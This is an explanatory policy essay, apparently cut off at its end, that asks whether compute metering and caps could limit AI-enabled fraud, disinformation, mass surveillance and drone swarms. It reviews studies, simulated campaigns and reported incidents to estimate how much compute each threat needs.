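# Compute metering as a governance tool: what it can and cannot prevent in AI-enabled attacks

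## What compute metering is and why it might limit attacks

Compute metering means measuring how much computing power, or "compute", a person, company or state uses for artificial intelligence (AI), usually in order to report, limit or refuse that use. Developers need compute to build an AI model, and anyone who runs the model needs it too. Metering attracts policymakers because the chips that supply compute are physical objects that somebody has to make, house and power, whereas people can copy the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, at almost no cost.

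One hope for metering is that a limit on compute would make AI-enabled attacks smaller or rarer, with fewer fraudulent phone calls or break-ins to company networks, for example. This is plausible for some attacks, but arithmetic rules it out for others. Showing why requires a few definitions.

### Compute, FLOP and tokens

Compute is the calculation a computer does. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single arithmetic step on numbers that may have a decimal point, such as multiplying 1.3 by 2.4. For language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, compute can also be measured in tokens, the word fragments in which they read and write text. A 150-word email is roughly 200 tokens. A token budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may read and write in one attempt at a task.

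A developer uses training compute once, to create a model, and the finished model uses inference compute each time it runs. For example, the company behind a phone's dictation feature paid for the training before the phone went on sale, and each message the owner dictates uses a little inference compute.

Training a leading model takes far more compute than running it once. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) use an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They assume a chip rated at 990 trillion operations a second, working at 30% of that rate and rented at $5.60 an hour. At that rate, training would take about 19 million chip-hours and cost roughly $100 million; a single chip would need over 2,000 years. By a common rule of thumb, running a language model uses about two FLOP per token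 for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A model with 30 billion parameters therefore uses about 6 × 10^10 FLOP per token, and the compute used to train GPT-4 would be enough for this smaller model to generate more than 300 trillion tokens. Most AI compute still goes to inference, because so many people run models so often. Amazon's cloud business once put inference at 90% of its workload.

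For years, training compute was a fair guide to what a model could do. It is a poorer guide now because developers have learned to get better answers by using more compute when the model runs, either by letting it reason at length or by having it try many times and keeping the best attempt. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) calls this improvement "inference gain" and notes that, within limits, it lets small models match larger ones. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) illustrates the possible effect with hypothetical figures, in which a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that samples and reasons at length. A meter that counts only training compute would miss this difference.

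Writers disagree about whom this helps. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, expects heavy use of inference compute to reduce the importance of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The downloaded files are presumably worth less to somebody who cannot afford to run them at length. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the gap between open-weight and proprietary models shrinks and malicious users may switch to the open ones. Both could be right, since heavy use of inference compute would help an attacker who can run a downloaded model on a rack of chips but put one with only a laptop at a disadvantage.

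### Measuring, capping and refusing

The word "metering" often covers three acts with different effects: measuring how much compute an actor uses, capping that amount, and refusing access. Measuring compute does not stop an attack, though the record may help an investigator afterwards. A cap shrinks or slows whatever the actor is doing, and it works without anyone knowing what that is. Refusing access requires a judgement about the actor, so somebody has to find out who the actor is.

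Companies that sell access to models already do all three, using a separate system for each. Ansari reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four count tokens per request, limit how fast a customer may send them, and restrict access by account. The limits vary with the customer's standing. In May 2026, Anthropic's Tier 1 customers could send 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, while Tier 4 customers could send 4,000 requests and up to 10 million tokens. Because these limits only control pace, a customer sending 30,000 tokens a minute could still send 43 million in a day if no spending limit intervened, and a customer with ten accounts could send ten times that. Ansari rates these systems as ready for use, but they hold up only when the company serving the model cooperates and the user has low or middling skill. Ansari rates none of the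 study's twenty mechanisms as adequate against a capable state that runs models itself.

Legislators have mostly chosen a different tool, the compute threshold, which is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. It does not limit how much compute a developer can use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats it as a trigger for closer scrutiny, such as tests of what the model can do.

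Whichever act a government has in mind, somebody has to do the counting, and there are four places to do it.

A developer can log the total FLOP used in a training run, and outsiders can often estimate it from what the developer publishes. That count covers people who make models, but not an attacker who downloads a finished one.

Most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which charge by the chip-hour and so already have to record usage. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) divides the provider's technical work into verifying identities, classifying workloads and accounting for compute. Verifying identities corresponds to a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, a duty borrowed from banking to establish who the customer is. Classifying workloads means inferring from outside signals what kind of job a set of chips is running. For instance, a cluster that serves a chatbot has constant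 internet traffic, while one that trains a model mostly reads data stored on site.

Model providers keep the most detailed records of compute use, counting the tokens in each request and linking each request to a customer. These records cover only people who use the provider's service, which excludes anyone running an open-weight model on their own machine.

The fourth option is to put the meter in the chip itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys such mechanisms, and Sastry and colleagues sketch two: a chip that keeps a secure log of its work for an inspector, and a chip that slows down or stops when its licence lapses. A meter in the chip would move with the hardware, regardless of who owned the building. This is the least developed of the four options because the meter would have to be built into the chip or added through an update.

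### The case for governing compute, and its gap

The paper by Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, gives the standard argument for governing AI through compute. The argument relies on four properties of compute.

Compute is *detectable* because large clusters use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 leading chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. It is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can prevent others from using it. Algorithms are harder to restrict, and the US government tried and failed to restrict RSA encryption in the 1970s. Compute is also *quantifiable*, since chips have known speeds and inspectors can count them, whereas talent is harder to measure. Finally, its *supply is concentrated*. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only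 the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia holds over 90% of the market for designing data-centre processors.

The paper argues that these properties would give a government three capacities. *Visibility* is knowing who is developing and using advanced AI, for example through reports from cloud companies. *Allocation* is steering AI by deciding who gets compute, as when a state subsidises chips for university researchers or denies them to a rival. *Enforcement* is the power to respond when somebody breaks a rule, and it includes caps and refusals.

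The last property holds better for making chips than for using them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to *AI scaling*, a collection of estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Even with the labs inside Google and Meta included, the share is probably under half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. A regulator who monitored only these labs would probably miss most of the world's AI compute.

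Sastry and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap: small-scale uses of compute, such as specialised AI for military use, could pose major risks and will probably need other kinds of policy. AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. They also concede that compute governance will work less well on small deployments, especially when anyone can download the model.

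Part of the gap is deliberate. The same authors recommend that governments exempt small-scale computing, including laptops, phones and gaming computers, because monitoring it would intrude on private life and burden ordinary business for little gain. They estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, add that a measure strict enough to cover a small dangerous model would also cover harmless models of the same size.

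Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues raise this themselves and call suspicion about it "healthy". *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), on civilian control of military AI, still builds on the framework's properties and capacities. But it objects to measuring compute by volume, because a small cluster that authenticates military commands may matter more than a huge one that does routine work.

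### Puri's claim about scale

If small amounts of compute stay unmetered, a limit can only help against attacks that need large amounts. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, comes close to saying so. Most of the paper argues, from simulated fraud and disinformation campaigns on ordinary hardware, that governments have neglected small models. But in reply to an objection, Puri grants that compute policies can still limit an attacker's ability to scale up where "attack surface area scales meaningfully with compute". In security work, attack surface normally means the openings in a defender's system. Here it must mean all the targets and openings that an attacker can reach.

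Puri gives automated drone swarms and mass surveillance as examples of attacks that grow with scale. Designing a deadly pathogen, by contrast, might take very little compute and still end in catastrophe. Puri also mentions a disinformation campaign that may have influenced Brexit with a modest 50,000 to 100,000 posts.

Puri makes this argument in two short paragraphs without data, and none of the simulated campaigns involves drones or surveillance, so it is a sensible hypothesis rather than a finding. Puri also uses "compute metering" loosely, to cover both American export controls, which deny chips to certain buyers, and the European Union's training threshold, which does not deny anything to anyone. The claim is easier to examine if we read it as being about caps on compute.

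A simple expression makes it more exact:

harm = targets reached × chance of success per target × harm per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) provides a precedent. It models nine kinds of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. The shorter version combines the first two factors into "targets reached".

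A cap acts most directly on that first factor. If an attacker has an amount of compute C and each target requires an amount c, the attacker can reach at most C/c targets, so halving C halves the maximum. More efficient models can cancel this effect. If c falls to a tenth of its earlier value, an attacker whose compute has been cut by 90% can reach as many targets as before. Compute also may not be what limits the attacker. If a fraudster has enough compute to telephone a million people but only a thousand bank accounts for receiving stolen money, a cap would have to cut compute very deeply before it limited the fraud.

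The estimates that Murray and colleagues collected point towards this second problem. The number of attempts per attacker was not the biggest source of the change that AI brought in any of their nine models, and the recorded reasons include fear of police detection and a lack of infrastructure. This evidence is thin, since most of the estimates came from a language model playing the part of security experts, and the researchers call their results illustrative.

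The chance of success can also depend on compute, which Puri's wording leaves out. If an attack works one time in twenty, each try is independent, and failure has no consequences for the attacker, then ten tries give a 40% chance of at least one success and fifty give 92%. Where a model can keep trying against the same target, a smaller token budget means fewer tries, so a cap could reduce harm even if the number of targets stays the same.

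Compute metering mostly cannot reduce the harm each successful attack causes, because that harm depends on factors such as how much money the victim has or how easily a disease spreads. A partial exception is when AI lets an attacker take on bigger and better-defended victims, which Murray and colleagues call "target uplift". They found no clear sign of it in their models of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and mixed results for attacks on infrastructure.

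A compute cap can reduce the expected loss from mass fraud without reducing the risk of a catastrophe that takes little compute, as two hypothetical attacks show. Suppose a fraud campaign reaches 100,000 people, succeeds with one in a thousand and takes $2,000 each time. The expected loss is $200,000, and a cap that cuts the number of people reached by 90% reduces it to $20,000. Suppose another attacker makes a single attempt with a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of damage, for an expected loss of $1 billion. If the attempt needs only a thousandth of the attacker's compute, cutting that compute by 90% doesn't reduce the expected loss, because the attacker still has enough for the attempt. To prevent it, the cap would have to be below the compute needed for that one attempt, which is low enough to restrict the ordinary uses that Sastry and colleagues want left alone.

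This is in tension with another of their recommendations, which is to reserve compute controls for harms so large that nobody could compensate for them afterwards. Those harms are the most worth preventing in advance, but a cap on use does least to prevent them when causing them takes little compute. The two positions are consistent only if the dangerous model itself takes a lot of compute to train. A limit on training could then work before the model exists, however much compute it later takes to run, but not once the model's files are public.

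Four questions turn the claim into something one can check against an actual or simulated attack:

1. How much compute did it take?
2. Whose compute was it: the attacker's own, rented, stolen, or a model provider's?
3. Could a meter at any of the four places have recorded it?
4. Would a limit have reduced the harm?

The fourth question is the hardest because it is about what would have happened under a cap, and favorable answers to the other three do not settle it. An attacker might use a great deal of compute on rented chips, and the provider might record every token, but a cap could still leave the damage unchanged if the attacker had compute to spare.

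## Fraud, disinformation and deepfake campaigns on consumer hardware

Every extra message or call in a fraud or disinformation campaign uses a little more compute, so a compute cap might limit these campaigns. How much it would achieve depends on how much compute a campaign needs. Puri estimated this for four kinds of campaign and found that most could run on one or a few chips that anyone can buy.

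### Four simulated campaigns

Puri based the size of each simulated campaign on real events. These were an email fraud that cost a company more than $46 million in 2015, the production of about 100,000 sexual deepfake images of the kind criminals use for extortion, telephone fraud with a cloned voice, and a botnet (a network of automated social media accounts) that posted roughly 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum. The email fraud and the botnet predate modern generative AI, so for these two Puri estimates what AI would need to do the work that people or simpler software did.

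To get from a campaign to an amount of compute, Puri broke it into text, image and audio tasks. The botnet needs only short pieces of text, while a phone fraud needs speech recognition, a written reply and synthetic speech. Puri then ran small open models on a V100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia launched in 2017, and recorded the arithmetic and memory traffic that each kind of task required. Adding up the tasks gives the campaign's total compute, and dividing by the time available gives the speed that the attacker's hardware must reach:

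required speed = compute for all the tasks ÷ time available

The operator of a botnet can take weeks to generate its posts, so a slow chip is enough. An AI-run scam call needs fast hardware, even though the job is small, because each reply has to come within a second or two.

Historical records leave some details uncertain, such as the length of each post, and nobody knows what size of model an attacker would choose. Puri therefore used Monte Carlo simulation, running each campaign many times with random values. For the botnet, each trial drew a number of posts between 50,000 and 100,000, a post length of 50 to 100 tokens, a model with 2 billion to 30 billion parameters and a duration of 15 to 30 days. Puri kept the middle 95% of the results, then multiplied the upper end by ten to allow for extra work, such as background research or lengthy reasoning, and divided the lower end by ten to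 allow for more efficient software.

Even with these wide margins, a large part of each campaign's estimated range fell within the capacity of a single V100 or a single M2 Ultra, a chip in Apple's desktop computers. American export controls covered neither chip when Puri wrote. The capacity of ten V100s, which Puri says would cost only thousands of dollars on eBay, exceeded the upper estimate for every campaign.

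The botnet result can be checked against the rule of thumb that running a language model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. The campaign writes at most 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. A model with 30 billion parameters would need 6 × 10^17 FLOP to write them, about one thirty-millionth of the estimate for training GPT-4. A regulator looking for heavy users of compute would have no reason to notice the campaign.

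### Are small models good enough?

These estimates assume that a model with fewer than 30 billion parameters can do the job. To support this assumption, Puri collected data on more than 5,000 open models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. The data included each model's average score on six tests of skills such as mathematics and following instructions. For each date, Puri took the models that beat a given score and found the size that a quarter of them did not exceed. For a score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year. Closed models also became cheaper. OpenAI charged $120 per million tokens of GPT-4's output in early 2023, and Puri puts the comparable GPT-4.1 at about a fifteenth of that price.

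Puri acknowledges weaknesses in this evidence. Developers may have tuned their models to the tests, and a high score does not make a model useful for any particular task. The highest average on the leaderboard was only 52%, so 35% was a modest standard even then. Puri also had to infer each model's age from the date its developer first uploaded a configuration file.

The simulations measured compute but did not test whether anyone would be deceived. Experiments on people provide more direct evidence. Puri cites one in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were about as politically persuasive as many larger ones, and another in which people recognised fake faces from a model with under a billion parameters only about 60% of the time. But a convincing face is only one part of a fraud, and Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small could carry out the campaigns.

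*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested ten current models as the seller in a common online scam, which offers free furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. One of them, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, got the simulated buyer to pay in 74% of its 120 conversations. This was close to the 73% average across all conversations in which a model agreed to act as the seller, although six of the other nine models did better. The main weakness is that the same model also played the buyer, and Squire had told every buyer to want the furniture. When the buyer distrusted strangers and wanted proof of the seller's identity, the Qwen model succeeded only once in 30 attempts. The experiment shows that a model of this size can carry on the scam conversation, but it doesn't measure how many real people would pay.

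At least one real campaign has probably used an even smaller model. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes a Russian influence network that set up more than 300 websites in 2025, most of them posing as news outlets. Recorded Future, a company that tracks online threats, thinks the network likely wrote articles with modified versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The network ran its models on its own equipment, which Russian military intelligence reportedly helped to fund, so no cloud company or model provider could count the tokens.

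### Why lowering the limit does not help

If existing limits are too high to affect these campaigns, a government could lower them, but Puri argues that this would hinder ordinary work before it affected the campaigns. To support this, Puri estimated the compute needed for five business and academic jobs. The table compares those estimates with a range for the botnet, calculated here from Puri's inputs and the rule of thumb above, without the tenfold margins.

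| Job | Amount of work | Compute (trillion FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing calls | 20-seat call centre, 8 hours | 10 to 100 |
| Screening email for phishing | 1,000 employees, 8 hours | 100 to 1,000 |
| Recognising objects for a self-driving car | 4 hours of driving | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Predicting protein structures with AlphaFold | 559 proteins | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Training a recommendation engine | One training run | 1 million to 10 million |
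| *Simulated botnet* | *50,000 to 100,000 posts* | *10,000 to 600,000* |

By the study's own figures, the two smallest of these jobs use less compute than the botnet, contrary to Puri's claim that every job needs more than any of the campaigns. The email figure also seems to contain an error. A thousand employees who each receive 100 emails of 100 tokens would give the filter 10 million tokens to read, but Puri counts 800,000. With 10 million, a day of screening takes about 10,000 trillion FLOP, as much as the smallest version of the botnet uses in its entire run. The ordinary jobs also last for hours, while the botnet runs for weeks. If all of them ran for a few weeks, only the call centre would still use clearly less than the botnet.

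Puri's conclusion therefore holds in a slightly weaker form. Suppose a government capped every user at 10,000 trillion FLOP a month, enough for only the smallest version of the botnet. The protein researchers could not finish their 559 structures, nobody could train the recommendation engine, and a company with a thousand employees would run out of compute for its phishing filter after about a day.

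A government could try to avoid this by exempting businesses it knows. That would turn the cap into a system of licences, which no cloud company or model provider could enforce on a chip in somebody's desktop computer. It would also be hard to tell the jobs apart from outside. In Puri's comparison, Whisper, a speech recognition model, transcribes calls for the call centre and would do the same for the fraudster using a cloned voice.

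For these reasons Puri looks beyond compute to tests of what a model can do, AI that detects AI-generated fraud, hidden watermarks in synthetic media, and public education. Puri does not think any of these is easy. For instance, a telephone fraud script may look much like an ordinary telemarketing script, so a text filter could struggle to tell them apart.

### What fraud operations have used

Puri's simulations focus on attackers using their own hardware, but the fraud operations we know most about used somebody else's. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking survivors, for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. In these scams, workers befriend a victim over weeks or months before senior staff steer them into a fake investment. The researchers asked 34 of the insiders about AI, and all 34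 reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate messages, polish them or draft replies.

In one scam division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did the early conversational work that a model might take over. Yet no insider described a fully automated scam, mainly because, they said, trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model by the token. This is a rare case in which the price of compute already limits an attacker's use of automation, and a cap that kept the price high might delay automation further. But the syndicates would presumably go on using forced labour, so the number of victims might not fall.

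Automation could also make each conversation more effective. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers exchange messages for a week with two partners, a person and a model, without telling them that one was a model. When each partner then asked them to install a harmless app, 46% complied with the model and 18% with the person. The trial was small, and the human partners had only six hours of training, whereas real scammers may have months of practice. If the difference holds up, AI makes a scam more likely to succeed with each target, and capping the number of targets would not change that.

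The cost barrier is probably much lower for short scams. Squire's 1,200 conversations cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents each, including the tokens for the simulated buyer. If one real buyer in a thousand paid the $70 that the seller in the experiment asked for, the fraudster would spend about $15 on the model for each payment. A tenfold rise in token prices would then wipe out the profit. A limit on compute could therefore hurt the least profitable scams, unless the fraudster responded by downloading a model.

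Model providers have found larger operations among their own customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably based in Cambodia, that used a group of ChatGPT accounts and one account for automated access. The scam was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, though this estimate is based on the scammers' own messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, which also had hundreds of targets.

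OpenAI could count every token these groups used, but the count would not have looked unusual. A scam that used 20,000 tokens a day on each of 500 targets would use 10 million tokens a day, less than a quarter of what Anthropic's Tier 1 limit would let one customer send. In the second case, OpenAI began its investigation after a lead from WhatsApp. Reading the messages does not reliably expose such a scam either. When Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular content filters, the filters flagged none of them, probably because friendly conversation looks harmless. OpenAI eventually stopped the accounts by banning them, which is a refusal of access rather than a cap on use.

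Other frauds need so few targets that a cap that cut a fraudster's calls by 90% would do little to prevent them. In January 2024, criminals used a single video conference with AI-generated participants to get the engineering firm Arup to transfer $25 million. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey that includes the case, reports that real-time voice cloning now runs on consumer hardware.

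This record is biased because OpenAI can report only on people who use its models, so fraudsters who run a model at home are largely missing. Mai (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, notes in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime* that incident reports rarely specify the model. Mai also found that text models, including "uncensored" ones, gave only limited practical help with fraud, although the uncensored models scored higher. That finding concerns advice to a human criminal, so it is compatible with Squire's result, in which the model did the talking itself.

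### Posts, audiences and votes

Influence campaigns use both hosted and downloaded models, which makes it hard for any one provider to limit them. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose status reports described a programme with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models. ChatGPT had refused the user's request to help plan a campaign against a Japanese politician, but a later status report indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already noted that more of the groups the company banned were using several models, so a single provider's token count would cover only part of their work.

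The harm such campaigns do is less clear. If the Brexit botnet really influenced the referendum with so few posts, as Puri suggests, a cap on compute would be nearly useless against disinformation.

The source that Puri cites for this influence does not establish it. In *Brexit and bots*, Bruno, Lambiotte and Saracco (2021) studied Twitter around the British general election of December 2019, more than three years after the referendum. They describe the effect of social networks on election results as "still debated". They found that bots rose from about 2% of the users discussing Brexit to 11% on election day, but only around 4% of ordinary users' retweets and quotations involved bots or accounts that Twitter had suspended.

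In *The Brexit Botnet and User-Generated Hyperpartisan News*, Bastos and Mercea (2019) identified the botnet as 13,493 accounts that tweeted about the referendum and disappeared shortly afterwards. Another version of the study, *The Brexit Botnet and Hyperpartisan Twitter*, adds that the accounts were good at starting small and medium-sized chains of retweets, but the content had a remarkably short life. Puri dates the campaign to two weeks in 2017, but City St George's, the London university that publicised the research, says the accounts were active in the two weeks before and after the vote in June 2016. Some of the posts may therefore have come too late to influence voters.

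The botnet's 65,000 posts were also a small part of the conversation, equal to about 0.5% of the 13.2 million tweets that Gorrell, Roberts and colleagues collected from the run-up to the referendum. Misleading claims by politicians spread more widely. *Partisanship, Propaganda and Post-Truth Politics* (2019) found two of these claims in about ten times as many tweets as a separate set of accounts, run by Russian trolls, had posted on Brexit.

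None of these studies measured votes, so they cannot rule out that the botnet had an effect. But they give good reason to doubt that it decided the referendum, so it is a poor example of a small campaign with a large impact.

Even if 65,000 posts achieve little and only an enormous campaign is dangerous, a cap would not prevent one, because text is too cheap to generate. A campaign a thousand times larger than Puri's upper figure would write 100 million posts and use 6 × 10^20 FLOP. On the assumptions that Sastry and colleagues used to price GPT-4's training, this would take about 560 hours on one rented chip and cost roughly $3,100. Generating text usually uses a chip less efficiently than training does, so the real bill might be several times higher, but a state could easily pay it.

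Getting people to read the posts is much harder. In one Russian operation that OpenAI uncovered, a user generated seven posts with a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X under different accounts. One post had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The two posts took practically the same compute to generate. Platforms took down almost 200 accounts from the campaign against the Japanese politician within days, according to its operators, and none of the videos that OpenAI found from it had more than four views.

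The Russian network with 300 websites shows the same unevenness. Recorded Future found 35 sites in the network aimed at Americans, 29 of which had neither carried its original stories nor been mentioned on social media. The company still considers the network's impact significant because sympathetic influencers share its stories with their existing audiences.

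## Mass surveillance and drone swarms

Frauds and disinformation campaigns take too little compute for a cap to do much about them, but Puri expects compute metering to work better against mass surveillance and automated drone swarms, because for these threats scale "certainly does directly increase severity". Puri does not measure either threat. Watching ten million people does seem worse than watching ten thousand, and a thousand drones worse than ten, but a cap helps only if compute limits the size of the operation.

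### What it costs to read or watch a population

Staffing traditionally limited surveillance. In an interview quoted by New Savanna (2026), a guest of the journalist Ezra Klein recalled an American intelligence agency estimating that it would need eight million analysts to process all the data it collects in a year. The guest could not remember which agency, so the number is only a rough guide.

The figure of eight million analysts is still useful for comparing people with models. If each analyst read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year, together they would read 240 trillion words, or about 320 trillion tokens. Using the rule of thumb of 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 30 billion parameters would need 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP to read the same amount, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. At the chip speed and rental price that Sastry and colleagues assumed, this would cost about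 $100 million, or $13 per analyst replaced. The model would miss things that a good analyst would catch, but no agency could hire eight million good analysts.

The same method gives rough costs for particular kinds of surveillance. The table assumes three-minute calls at 150 words a minute, 20,000 tokens of calls and messages per person per day, and 1,000 tokens for each camera image. The camera count, about 70 million in the United States in 2018, comes from a court brief quoted in *I want the deal that the US government got*.

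| What the model processes | Tokens a day | Chips running constantly | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million phone calls an hour | 14 billion | 34 | $1.7 million |
| All calls and messages of 100 million people | 2 trillion | 4,700 | $230 million |
| 70 million cameras, one image every 10 seconds | 600 trillion | 1.4 million | $69 billion |

These figures leave out transcription, storage and the cost of collecting the data, and they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Using a model with 3 billion parameters, for instance, would cut them all by 90%. But the gap between the figures for words and video is much larger than tenfold. In The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), David Bader, a professor at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, says that building profiles of millions of Americans was once "computationally impractical" and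 is now trivial. His claim seems right for calls and messages, but not for continuous video.

A cap would have to be as low as a few dozen chips to stop a government from reading a million calls an hour, and many universities and ordinary companies use more than that. Watching every camera would take 1.4 million chips, which would draw more than 1,700 megawatts before cooling, based on power figures from Sastry and colleagues. The operation would therefore be very hard to hide, and few governments could pay for it.

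A government could cut the number of chips it needs from 1.4 million to about 24,000 by processing one image a minute from a tenth of the cameras. This might be enough for some purposes, because officers can now search video by describing what they want. Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, quotes a Financial Times report whose examples include finding a vehicle that has driven past the same spot several times. With fewer images, such a search would miss more. Video surveillance fits Puri's claim fairly well, since a cap would leave more of the population unwatched for more of the time.

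A government's ability to carry out mass surveillance may be limited by access to footage before it is limited by compute. The court brief argues that the devices and data streams for watching a whole population already exist, but the cameras it counts are in places such as airports, car parks and shops, and belong to many different owners. A government would have to persuade or compel those owners to share their footage.

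### Unit 8200 and the Chinese censors

The best-documented case of surveillance on this scale involves Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the US National Security Agency. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, draws on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. According to these sources, the unit's own servers could hold the phone calls of tens of thousands of suspects, while Microsoft's Azure cloud platform let it store the calls of millions of Palestinians. The project's goal was to store "a million calls an hour".

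The account supports Puri's view that scale increases severity. Three intelligence sources said the unit used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank described searching the archive for an excuse when the army wanted to arrest somebody without a good enough reason, and said that almost nobody in the occupied territories was now "clean". An archive limited to suspects would not have made such searches possible. The Israeli army denies that Microsoft stored or processed data for it.

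The case gives less support to the idea that compute was the limit, because the unit mainly ran short of storage, which a meter that counts FLOP would not record. According to the leaked documents, Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. If all of it were phone calls, a model with 30 billion parameters could process the transcripts once for about $750,000. One source said that buying servers and processors would have been significantly cheaper than moving the data to Microsoft, although others thought the collection was too large for military servers alone.

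Compute does not seem to have been the main obstacle to analysing the calls either. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* describes the unit's attempt to build its own language model. OpenAI had refused to give the unit direct access to a model, and existing models handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects. The unit also lacked expertise until the Gaza war brought in reservists from technology companies. It got its dialect data from the intercepted conversations, and one source said the training data came to 100 billion words.

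The size of this model is not public. If it had 30 billion parameters, training it on that many words would take about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, since training uses roughly three times as much compute per token as running a model. That is about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4. The unit was also already using smaller models to translate and search conversations, and intelligence sources said that these models, combined with large-scale surveillance, had made arrests significantly more frequent.

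China's censors face some of the same constraints. In *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) found that AI now does much of the country's online censorship and can delete banned material within seconds. But their review of more than 100 job advertisements shows that companies still hire people to catch satire and coded speech, and to review posts in languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. Commercial models are weak in these languages because the market is too small to repay the investment, so the state is paying for its own models. Ryan and colleagues expect the need for human reviewers to shrink as the technology improves.

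### When the state runs the meter

A government that wants to watch its population would also set and enforce any compute cap there, and it would presumably exempt its own intelligence services. An effective limit would have to come from outside the government, either from a company that supplies the service or from another country that controls the supply of chips.

Microsoft's dealings with Unit 8200 are an example of a supplier enforcing limits on a customer. Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting. He said Microsoft had relied on its own business records and had not read any of the customer's content. The evidence included the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's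 subscriptions because the company's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

Microsoft had records of the use, but it began its review only after the Guardian published its article. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not see without breaching its customer's privacy. The data had probably gone by the time Microsoft acted. According to Guardian reporting reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, Unit 8200 appears to have moved it out of the country within days of the article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promises better reviews before it signs national security contracts. These reviews would check the customer and the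 purpose rather than the amount of compute.

American AI companies have also tried to limit surveillance by contract. The Hill reported that Anthropic lost its Defense Department contract in a dispute over using its models to monitor Americans. According to an OpenAI researcher's post on Windows On Theory, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), OpenAI's agreement with the department rules out domestic mass surveillance, including through the analysis of commercially available data. The researcher welcomes outside scrutiny of the deal and notes that the public might never have learned of the NSA's overreach without the whistleblower Edward Snowden. Counting tokens would not reveal such overreach, because an agency translating foreign broadcasts might use as many tokens as one reading its citizens' messages.

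A compute cap would therefore mainly constrain a government that wants to analyse video continuously and has to import its chips or rent them abroad. It would do little to stop a government from monitoring calls and messages. The cost estimates behind this conclusion are rough, and much of the detail about the Israeli case comes from anonymous sources, although Microsoft's records support some of it.

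### Drones carry their own compute

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate their actions with little human control. If every drone carries its own computer, the swarm's total compute grows with the number of drones, as Puri's argument requires. But none of this compute has to be in a data centre.

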